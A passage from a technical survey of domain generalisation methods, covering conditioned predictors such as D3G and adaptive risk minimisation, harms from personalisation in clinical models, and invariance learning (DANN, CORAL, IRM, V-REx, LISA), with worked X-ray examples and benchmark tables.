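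To choose between the explanations, they trained a linear classifier to predict the style of a PACS image from $z$. Its accuracy was 96–100% with the domain loss and 62–91% without it, depending on the left-out style. They take the accuracy without the domain loss as support for the first explanation, since it is well above chance.

This seems to be weak support. The same test predicted the style from plain ERM's features 90–98% of the time, so those features revealed the domain more clearly than the unsupervised $z$ did, yet ERM still scored lower. The unsupervised $z$ predicted the *object* in the image 91–93% of the time, compared with 67–80% for the supervised version. Without the domain loss, the second network had become close to another object classifier. The two successful models share a structure in which one function of the image multiplies another. Extra size alone doesn't explain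 the gain, as the wider and deeper ERM models show.

FiLM's scaling and shift both seem to contribute. Average accuracy on the left-out PACS styles fell from 85.2% to 84.0% without the scaling and to 84.3% without the shift, though the uncertainty on individual styles was often as large as these differences. IRM and the adversarial method used the same pair of networks with the same FiLM layers, so a weaker architecture doesn't explain their lower scores.

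This is to be expected, because a predictor that computes $z$ from the image is still a function of the image alone, unlike a model that receives information from outside the image.

### D3G: borrowing from related domains

*Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses outside information of this kind. Its method, D3G, has one output head per training domain and a table of relations $a_{ij}$ that measure how similar domains $i$ and $j$ are. The relations come from metadata, such as the distance between two countries or known interactions between two proteins.

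The loss has two parts. The first trains each head on its own domain. The second, a consistency loss, requires the *other* heads to predict the example's label too, weighted by how closely their domains are related:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f^{(d)}(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\ell\left(\frac{\sum_{j\neq d}a_{dj}f^{(j)}(x)}{\sum_{j\neq d}a_{dj}},\ y\right)\right]$$

An example from Syria therefore also trains the heads of Syria's neighbours. This eases the shortage of data that separate heads create, because a head for a rare domain learns from related domains as well as its own. To predict for a test domain $t$, D3G takes the same kind of weighted average over all the heads:

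$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_d a_{dt}f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

Geographical distance is a crude guide to similarity, so D3G mixes fixed and learned relations between domains, $a_{ij}=\beta a^{\text{fixed}}_{ij}+(1-\beta)a^{\text{learned}}_{ij}$. A small network encodes each domain's metadata, and the learned relation between two domains is the similarity of their encodings. In a test on Asian satellite images, the fixed relations put Turkey close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, while the learned ones weakened those links. Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker links to European influence on Turkish housing.

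They also prove an error bound. Suppose that each domain's metadata gives a point in an $r$-dimensional unit cube, that the points are uniformly spread, and that nearby domains have similar prediction rules. D3G averages the heads of the domains within some distance $B$ of the test domain. Its excess risk, meaning its risk above that of the test domain's true rule, is then at most a constant times

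$$B+\sqrt{\frac{C/n}{N B^{r}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training domains, $n$ the size of the smallest one and $C$ the complexity of the heads. The first term is the cost of borrowing from domains that differ from the target. The second is the noise from limited data, since about $NB^r$ domains lie within reach. A wide reach raises the first term and lowers the second.

Balancing the two gives a bound that shrinks like $(C/nN)^{1/(r+2)}$. With two-dimensional locations ($r = 2$), halving the bound would take sixteen times as many domains. The theorem also assumes that domains with similar metadata have similar rules, and anyone applying it to a new problem would have to check this.

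In the experiments, every competing method also received the metadata as input features, so the comparison tests how methods use the metadata, not only whether they have it.

| Task and measure | ERM | Best other method | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temperatures, north to south (squared error) | 0.445 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| US temperatures, east to west (squared error) | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| FMoW, Asian countries only (worst-group accuracy) | 26.05 | 26.99 | 28.12 |
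| FMoW, *WILDS* version (worst-group accuracy) | 34.87 | 37.64 | 39.47 |
| Drug–protein binding, larger set (AUC, %) | 74.11 | 75.42 | 78.67 |
| Drug–protein binding, smaller set (AUC, %) | 71.91 | 73.57 | 77.24 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. D3G came first on all six, though its margin on the Asian images is small compared with ERM's reported uncertainty of 3.84 points. RaMoE, the mixture with one expert per domain, beat ERM on the *WILDS* images, with 36.51%, but not on the smaller protein set.

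Over two-fifths of D3G's lead over ERM on both the Asian images and the larger protein set comes from averaging many heads, without using any information about which domains are alike. When D3G weighted all heads equally, it still scored 26.93% on the images and 76.17% on the proteins. Fixed relations between domains raised the scores to 27.43% and 77.66%, and adding learned relations gave the full result. Learned relations alone did better than equal weights on the proteins but much worse on the Asian images, where they scored 21.18%.

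Yao and colleagues designed D3G for test domains that are absent from training, where a weighted average is the only option. Under subpopulation shift, each test domain has its own head, and the relations between domains mainly help the heads trained on little data. Crasto and Rolf tested D3G on domains that did appear in training and found that its worst-group performance was better than ERM's in FMoW but worse in PovertyMap.

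### Inferring the domain from a batch

Often nobody records the domain at test time. A single input may not reveal it, but several inputs from the same source can. For example, a handwritten shape may be a "2" or an "a", and a page of the same person's writing usually shows which one it is.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a predictor $f(\hat P_X,x)$, where $\hat P_X$ is the collection of unlabelled inputs from the test domain. Its motivating example is flow cytometry, which measures properties of thousands of individual blood cells. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to separate one type of cell from the others, and the boundary differs from patient to patient. Experts draw it without labels, by looking at how the whole sample is spread out.

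The method compares two examples by multiplying two similarities, one between the inputs and one between the samples they came from. A cell from a training patient therefore influences the prediction for a new cell only if both the cells and the patients are similar. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs determines the relation between inputs and labels, then with unlimited data the best such predictor matches the best classifier for each separate domain. The X-ray example meets this condition because the rate at which shadow and marker agree reveals how reliable the marker is. If the input distribution and the labelling rule vary independently, the batch does not improve the prediction.

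Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, brought the approach to deep networks. Each training step draws a batch of $K$ examples from a single group. An adaptation function $h$ sees the inputs without their labels and adjusts the prediction model's parameters, and the loss measures how well the adjusted model does on that same batch:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb E_{\text{group}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

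The simplest version of $h$ recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its features. Another version averages learned summaries of the inputs and passes the result to the predictor as an extra input. In a third, $h$ takes a gradient step on a learned loss that needs no labels.

One of their experiments is a proper case of subpopulation shift. They rotated MNIST digits by 0 to 130 degrees in steps of 10 and used the same rotations in training and testing. The two rarest rotations had only 108 training images each, out of 32,292. Accuracy on the worst rotation was 74.3% for ERM, 79.3% for group DRO, 82.8% for the best invariance method and 88.7% for the version with a learned summary.

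Part of that gain comes from sampling every group equally often, since ERM with equal sampling already reached 80.2%. The rest depends on forming batches by group, since the same model trained on mixed batches scored 78.2%. The model also doesn't need a full batch to adapt. When images arrived one at a time, it came close to its full accuracy within ten images.

Gupta and colleagues give the model the examples themselves instead of the summary. Their method, in-context risk minimisation, trains a transformer on sequences of inputs, each sequence from a single domain, to predict each label from the current input and all the earlier ones. They argue that averaging weakens the signal when only one or two past examples are relevant, whereas a transformer can pick those out. With no earlier inputs, the ideal version of this predictor is the same as the ERM predictor. As the context grows, it approaches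 the best predictor for that domain.

On handwriting from new writers, accuracy on the worst writer rose from 59.8% with no context to 70.6% with 50 examples, while ERM stayed at 59.0%. On the tumour images in *WILDS*, in-context training scored 92.0% with no context and 90.8% with 100 images, against 68.6% for ERM. The context added nothing at test time, so the benefit must have come from training. Training on sequences mixed from all the hospitals worked equally well, which suggests that the domains hardly mattered either, but on the handwriting data mixed sequences lost most of the gain. The tumour result resembles the missing domain loss in Monteiro and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, a method designed to use domains can beat ERM for other reasons, and an ablation is needed to find out whether the domains are responsible.

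### When does context add information?

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, state the conditions under which a set $S$ of other inputs from the same domain can improve the prediction of $y$ from $x$. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, both of these must hold:

$$I(d;S\mid x)>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(y;d\mid x)>0$$

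The left-hand condition requires the context to contain information about the domain that the input doesn't. The right-hand condition requires the label to depend on the domain even when the input is known. If either condition fails, the context doesn't help. If both hold, the context helps when it fully identifies the domain. Otherwise it may not help, because the information it adds about the domain may be irrelevant to the label.

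Under covariate shift, every domain has the same $P(y\mid x)$, so the right-hand condition fails and, with enough data, a model conditioned on the domain label has no advantage.

Both conditions are easy to test. A practitioner can compare the task accuracy of models trained with and without the domain label, then compare how well models predict the domain with and without context. Müller and colleagues did this on two standard image benchmarks and found no benefit on either. In PACS, a single image is enough to identify the style almost perfectly, and giving a model the true style didn't help it identify the object. In OfficeHome, a set of office objects in several styles, context helped to identify the style, but knowing the style didn't help to identify the object. The PACS result fits the architectural explanation of Monteiro and colleagues' gains on the same images, since the domain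 added no useful information there.

A batch can also show that the domain is new, in which case a conditioned predictor has no rule for it. Müller and colleagues measure the distance from the batch's summary to the summaries seen in training, and switch to an invariant model if that distance is too large. They tried this on Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in two training domains but is misleading in a third.

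| Model | Known domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, using a batch | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, using one image | 84.0 | 14.0 |

Switching between models based on a batch of images kept nearly all the accuracy of the better model in each case. A single image wasn't enough, because each coloured digit looks ordinary on its own and only the proportions across the batch are unusual. The researchers assumed they already had an invariant model, which is a demanding requirement.

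Gupta and colleagues warn that a model that adapts to its environment may also rely on harmful spurious correlations that predict well there.

### When the domain label makes a group worse off

Giving a predictor group attributes as inputs can make it less accurate for some groups, even when it lowers the overall error. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a logistic regression to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, with and without sex and age group as inputs. Including these attributes reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Similar effects appeared on test data.

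The cause can simply be a model that is too rigid. Suppose a dataset contains 25 young men and 25 old women who are all ill, and 24 young women and 27 old men who are all healthy. A model without group attributes predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. A linear classifier that takes sex and age as separate inputs can add a score for being young and a score for being female, but it can't represent that people with either attribute alone are ill while people with both are healthy. The best it can do is predict "ill" for everyone except the old men. This reduces the total to 24 errors, but they are all young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

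In a linear model, appending a domain code to the input changes only the constant term, so every domain still shares the same feature weights. ERM minimises errors over the whole population, so it can fit weights that increase one group's errors if they reduce the total. Choosing between models by average accuracy can do similar damage, since the features that suit one group may be wrong for another.

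Suriyakumar and colleagues require that every group do at least as well as it would under a model that ignores group attributes, and that no group do better by claiming to be another. Logistic regression with sex and age (or HIV status and age) as separate inputs significantly violated a requirement for at least one group in four of six clinical datasets when judged by error rate, and in five when judged by ranking or calibration.

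Stronger mechanisms for using the label can, in principle, solve this problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that no group loses on the training data if the model class can fit every group as well as a dedicated model would, a condition that training a separate model for each group satisfies. On the apnoea data, separate models cut the test error from 34.2% with appended attributes to 26.2%, and on one set of cardiac patients they removed every violation.

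A gain in training may not carry over to new patients. To guarantee that it does, Suriyakumar and colleagues need a number of examples that grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so a group whose error falls by two points needs about 25 times as many members as one whose error falls by ten. On a dataset of intensive-care patients grouped by HIV status and age, separate models lowered the overall test error by 0.4 points but raised one group's error by 23.3 points. No single technique avoided violations in every case. In another dataset, giving each combination of sex and age its own input fixed a violation for old men but created one for old women.

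D3G's consistency loss and the FiLM penalty both let domains differ while tying them to each other or to a common model. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to check each group and use the generic model's predictions where using group attributes increases error. They tried it on 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, using sex and race to predict death in intensive care. The attributes lowered overall test error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" category. Reverting to the generic model for those two groups removed the harm and kept the gains for everyone else.

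Choosing the best of three models for each group, including one trained on that group alone, did better still. For Black women, the group's own model had an error of about 26%, compared with about 59% for the generic model and 55.5% for the model with appended attributes. But the test set was a fifth of the data, about 413 patients across six groups. The smallest groups therefore had few test patients, which makes the check least reliable for the groups that most need it.

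## What does it mean to learn invariant features, and how is it done?

Invariance learning looks for a single rule that works in every domain, whereas a conditioned predictor learns a rule for each domain. Researchers use "invariant" for at least four different conditions, and a feature can meet one while failing another.

### Four conditions

In the table, $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features a model computes and $f$ for the whole predictor. Each condition must hold for every pair of domains $d$ and $d'$.

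| What must be the same | Formula | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of features | $P_d(\Phi(x))=P_{d'}(\Phi(x))$ | Features that are more common in some domains than in others |
| Distribution of features given the label | $P_d(\Phi(x)\mid y)=P_{d'}(\Phi(x)\mid y)$ | Features that vary by domain among examples with the same label |
| Relation of label to features | $P_d(y\mid\Phi(x))=P_{d'}(y\mid\Phi(x))$ | Features that imply different label probabilities in different domains |
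| Risk | $R_d(f)=R_{d'}(f)$ | Predictors that do better in some domains than in others |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses "invariant representations" for features that meet either of the first two conditions and "invariant predictor" for a model whose features meet the third.

The X-ray example shows how much the conditions can differ. In the first two rows, the marker's meaning reverses at hospital B and half the patients at each hospital are ill. The last three rows change hospital B in other ways. Risk here means the error rate of a rule that follows the clue.

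| Clue, and what differs at hospital B | Same features | Same features given label | Same label given features | Same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow; nothing differs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marker; its meaning reverses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shadow; 80% of patients are ill | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shadow; 80% of films show one, but it means the same | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow and its clarity; more films are unclear | No | No | Yes | No |

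If 80% of B's patients are ill, a shadow appears on 65% of B's films instead of 50%, and a patient with a shadow has a 92% chance of being ill instead of 75%. But an ill patient is as likely to have a shadow as before, and diagnosing by the shadow is still right for 75% of patients. In the last row, a given film implies the same chance of illness at both hospitals, but B has more of the films on which mistakes are unavoidable.

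When each label has the same frequency in every domain, the second condition implies the third, by Bayes' theorem. The last row shows that the third doesn't imply the second. The right condition depends on what differs between the domains, which a designer has to know or guess before choosing a method.

### Matching the features: DANN and CORAL

Domain-adversarial training is designed to meet the first condition. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it for domain adaptation, where the source domain has labels and the target domain has only inputs. Under subpopulation shift, every training domain has labels, so the label loss can include examples from all of them.

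Their network, DANN, has three parts. A feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$ turns the input into features. A label predictor ($\theta_y$) uses the features to predict the label, and a domain classifier ($\theta_c$) uses the same features to predict the domain. Training looks for a balance point of

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_c}\ \ \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_c)$$

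The domain classifier learns to recognise the domain as well as it can, while the feature extractor learns to make this difficult. With learning rate $\mu$, each step changes the feature extractor by

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

Only the minus sign before $\lambda$ is unusual here. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the model can be trained with ordinary software.

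In a toy test, the source was 300 points in two interlocking crescents, one per label, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target. DANN classified every point correctly in both.

The theory behind the method is a bound on the target error. Leaving out terms for limited data,

$$\text{error}_{\text{target}}\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{source}}+\text{divergence}+\epsilon^*$$

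The divergence measures how well a classifier can use the features to tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier has error rate $\epsilon$, the divergence is about $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no errors. The last term, $\epsilon^*$, is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any single classifier can achieve. DANN reduces the first two terms.

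Arjovsky and colleagues object that users of the bound treat $\epsilon^*$ as a constant, although it depends on the representation. In the X-ray example, with A as the source and B as the target, a representation containing only the marker has excellent values for both divergence (zero) and source error (10%). But $\epsilon^*$, the lowest total error of any rule based on that representation, is 0.9, whereas following the shadow has a total error of 0.5. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 100% for the marker representation, and following the marker gives an error of 80%.

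Matching the features' distributions across domains also causes errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them will predict the same share of positives in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain must therefore get at least 40% of the second wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that training on the first domain alone could have produced a classifier that worked in both.

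Matching features separately for each label avoids this problem but can rule out useful features. Arjovsky and colleagues show this in a case with noisy labels where only the distribution of inputs varies between domains. Even though the raw input has the same relation to the label in every domain, almost any difference in the input distribution means that no informative representation meets the matching requirement.

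Correlation alignment, or CORAL, needs no domain classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, pass a batch from each of two domains through the same network and compute the covariance matrix of the $k$ features in each batch. They then add the difference between the two matrices, $C_a$ and $C_b$, to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2$$

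The double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the formula adds up the squared differences between corresponding covariances.

CORAL raised average accuracy in an unlabelled target domain from 70.1% to 72.1% on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of object photographed in three ways. The gain is modest, and the task was domain adaptation, not subpopulation shift. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method matches only second-order statistics, so the rest of the feature distribution can still differ between domains. The loss can be zero even when the feature means differ, because covariances don't depend on means.

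Training with either penalty can lead the model to keep the marker and drop the shadow, even if the features start with both clues. The two clues agree on 70% of films at A and 35% at B. A domain classifier can use this difference, which also makes the covariances differ. Dropping either clue removes the difference, but keeping the marker gives a lower label loss.

### The causal argument

One reason to expect a relation that holds in every training domain to hold elsewhere is that it may be causal. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the difference between causal and non-causal models. Predictions from the causes of a label generally keep working when someone intervenes on other parts of the system, but predictions from its effects may not, because an intervention can change how those effects arise.

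Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with one cause and one effect of the label $Y$:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1)$$

$N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor of $Y$ has these coefficients:

| Inputs used | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
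|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause is the same in both domains. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, uses this fact to search for causes. It fits a regression for each subset of the input variables, then tests whether the residuals (the prediction errors) have the same distribution in every domain. The true set of causes passes this test with high probability, so a variable that appears in every passing subset is very likely a cause. The method also gives confidence intervals for the size of each causal effect.

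The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. The method also assumes that the measured variables are the ones with causal roles, which is implausible for pixels. It fails on the example above too, because the residual $Y-X_1$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a test for equal distributions rejects the true cause.

The causal argument is meant to give robustness to more than mixtures of the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues consider every domain produced by an intervention that leaves the average label given its causes unchanged and keeps the noise within a finite range. They say that a predictor is invariant across all these domains if and only if it uses just the direct causes, and that this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. If someone fixes $X_2$ at one million, a predictor with a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$ is wrong by about 952,000, while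 the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected. Minimising the worst risk over the two training domains does not protect against this error, because $X_2$ follows the label closely in every mixture of them.

For the same reason, invariance increases error under subpopulation shift. The predictor that uses both variables, with weights fitted to the second domain, has a mean squared error of 0.93 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. The causal predictor's errors are 10 and 20, so its error is more than ten times as large on any mixture of these two domains.

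It can also be unclear which way causation runs. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when annotators label photographs, the image causes the label, so the relation between them is often stable and ERM has a good chance of working. If the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes the image, and the relation may vary between places. They expect invariance to help more in the second case. A stable feature need not be a cause of the label, however. The shadow in the X-ray example is an effect of illness, and the probability that a patient with a shadow is ill stays fixed only while the share of ill patients does.

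### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) drops the search over subsets and learns the representation instead. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and requires the same $w$ to be optimal in every domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

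Under squared error, this constrains only the average label, so unequal noise doesn't matter. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, IRM can keep the true cause, which invariant causal prediction rejects.

The problem has an outer level, which chooses $\Phi$ and $w$, and an inner level, which checks for each domain whether another classifier would do better on the same features. The results of these checks change whenever $\Phi$ does, so solving the problem directly would require a new optimisation for every domain at every training step.

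Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. An obvious choice is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain, but this behaves badly. Let the representation be $(X_1,\,cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious variable gets through, and let $w=(1,0)$. For any $c$ other than zero, the squared distance works out as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

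As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier compensates by putting an ever larger weight on the second feature, so the penalty grows without limit, then drops to zero at $c=0$. Gradient-based training would therefore move away from the right answer.

Instead, they penalise the gradient of each domain's risk with respect to $w$. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, this gradient is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example, its squared length is proportional to $c^2\sigma^4$, which is smooth in $c$ and has its minimum at $c=0$.

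There is one more difficulty. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but can push the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. (They prove that this loses nothing for linear predictors.) The result is IRMv1, the version that people can actually train:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_d\Big[R_d(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

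The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower a domain's risk. If it would, the model is under- or overconfident in that domain.

The X-ray clues make this easy to calculate. Code the label and each clue as +1 or −1, let the prediction be $k$ times the clue, and use squared error. For a clue with match rate $m$, the gradient at $w=1$ is

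$$2k\,\big(k-(2m-1)\big)$$

For the shadow, $2m-1$ is 0.5 at both hospitals, so $k=0.5$ makes the penalty zero. For the marker, a nonzero $k$ would have to be 0.8 at A and -0.6 at B, so only $k=0$, which ignores the marker, makes the penalty zero at both. The same happens if the marker merely weakens to 80% at B, since 0.8 and 0.6 still differ.

In practice the gradient comes from small batches, and squaring a noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same domain, which removes the bias.

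When the model has a single output, IRMv1 checks only one number per domain, which is a weak test for a condition as strong as invariance. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail on variants of Coloured MNIST. The number of training domains also matters. For linear models with $p$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all valid domains if there are more than $p-r+p/r$ sufficiently different training domains. With ten inputs and rank five, that means at least eight domains. They have no such guarantee for nonlinear models, though two domains were enough in their image experiment.

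### Equal risks: V-REx

Variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, is simpler. At each step it computes the risk in each of the $D$ training domains and penalises the variance of these risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_d R_d(\theta)+\beta\,\text{Var}\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_D(\theta)\}$$

Differentiating this shows its connection to robust optimisation. The gradient is a weighted sum of the domains' gradients, in which domain $d$ has weight

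$$1+\frac{2\beta}{D}\,(R_d-\bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. Domains with above-average risk count for more. With two domains at risks of 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta=100$, the weights are −4 and 6, so training deliberately makes the easier domain worse.

Those are the risks of following the marker when it matches 90% of the time at A and 80% at B. The marker's risks sum to 0.3 with a variance of 0.0025, while the shadow's sum to 0.5 with no variance. V-REx therefore selects the shadow when $\beta$ exceeds 80 and, like ERM, selects the marker when $\beta$ is below 80.

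Equal risk is a weaker condition than equal residual distributions, but it can still be enough to find causes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves this for linear models when the training domains set each variable to three different values. For any model other than the causal one, equal risk amounts to a quadratic equation in the value a variable is set to. The equation has at most two solutions, so three values rule the model out. The proof assumes that the data include all the causes of the label and that the label is equally predictable in every domain. The second assumption fails in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20.

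Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They propose a slightly different penalty, with a theory-based way to set its strength.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits with an artificial spurious correlation. They gave digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so the digit's shape matched the final label only 75% of the time. They coloured images red for label 1 and green for label 0, then swapped colours at random so that colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

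The table gives accuracy in per cent. The greyscale model, trained with ERM on images without colour, is a reference for what a network can learn from shape alone. The figures for V-REx, its minimax version and group DRO come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which used the same design.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
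| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relies mostly on colour. A rule that used only colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test, so part of ERM's training score comes from memorising noise. IRM and V-REx come within about seven points of the greyscale model, and neither requires anyone to identify colour as the problem. Their accuracy still falls three or four points from training to test, which suggests that they still rely somewhat on colour. Some results in this comparison come from settings tuned on the test domain, which a practitioner couldn't do.

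The design suits some conditions better than others. Each colour appears on about half the images in every domain, so a model trained to match the distribution of features across domains, as in DANN, can still use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching features within each label could work, because shapes and label frequencies are the same in every domain, but that it would fail if the mix of digits changed.

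IRM is also sensitive to such changes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes versions in which the two training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat random guessing in a search over 340 settings. V-REx did better but was still unreliable, beating random guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions.

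Like the new hospital in the X-ray example, the test domain is not a mixture of the training domains, so the experiment tests domain generalisation. If we instead define the groups as combinations of colour and label, the change from training to test is a subpopulation shift.

### LISA: invariance by mixing examples

LISA uses groups of this kind and adds no penalty to the loss. Yao and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that penalties are hard to design for varied datasets and can limit what a model is able to express. LISA changes the training examples instead and leaves the representation unconstrained. It blends two examples and their labels in a random proportion $t$:

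$$x_{\text{mix}}=t\,x_i+(1-t)\,x_j,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=t\,y_i+(1-t)\,y_j$$

For each batch, the algorithm randomly chooses one of its two kinds of pair. If the examples share a label but not a domain, such as a cow on grass and a cow on sand, the blend has a mixed background but is still labelled entirely "cow", so the background stops predicting the label. If they share a domain but not a label, such as a cow and a camel both on grass, a blend of 70% cow and 30% camel has a grassy background and a label that is 70% "cow". The background doesn't help predict that proportion, so the model has to use the animals.

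Yao and colleagues used both kinds of pair equally often on three datasets. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the domains are eight demographic identities, they used only pairs with the same label. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Upweighting gives small groups more weight in training, and plain mixup blends any two examples. The version of Coloured MNIST here is different from the one above.

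| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| V-REx | 70.2 | 73.6 | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| Plain mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Plain mixup with upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
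| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA beat every penalty-based invariance method on all four datasets, and the comparison with plain mixup shows that the choice of pairs matters. But upweighting alone achieves most of the same improvement. On Waterbirds, upweighting improves on ERM by 24.3 points and LISA by 25.5. LISA probably rebalances the groups as a side effect, because it repeatedly uses the 56 images of waterbirds on land when pairing them with waterbirds on water.

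Yao and colleagues also tested whether LISA's predictions were more invariant by measuring how much the distribution of the model's outputs differed between domains among examples with the same label. This is the second of the four conditions, applied to outputs. On Waterbirds the divergence was 1.888 for ERM, 1.122 for IRM and 0.134 for LISA. For a simple Gaussian model with two labels and two domains, they prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or plain mixup when there is enough data and the spurious correlation is strong. They assume that the difference between the two labels' average inputs is the same in both domains, which ensures that an invariant rule exists.

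LISA needs pairs of examples with the same label, which are hard to obtain in tasks such as object detection. On three datasets where domain and label are less strongly linked, including the satellite images of FMoW, Yao and colleagues got their best results by pairing examples with the same label regardless of domain.

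## Does training for invariance find the invariant features?

Training for invariance does not reliably find the invariant features. IRM came close to the best possible accuracy on Coloured MNIST, but later work found simple problems on which it and related methods still rely on the spurious feature. In most of these counterexamples, as in Coloured MNIST, the model is tested on a domain outside the training mixture, so they are relevant to subpopulation shift only if the groups are combinations of an attribute and a label.

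### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1, the trainable version of IRM, checks only whether rescaling the model's outputs would lower the risk in any domain. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this check while relying on a spurious feature. In the X-ray example, suppose the shadow matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital, while the marker matches it 80% of the time at one training hospital, 75% at the other and 10% at a new one.

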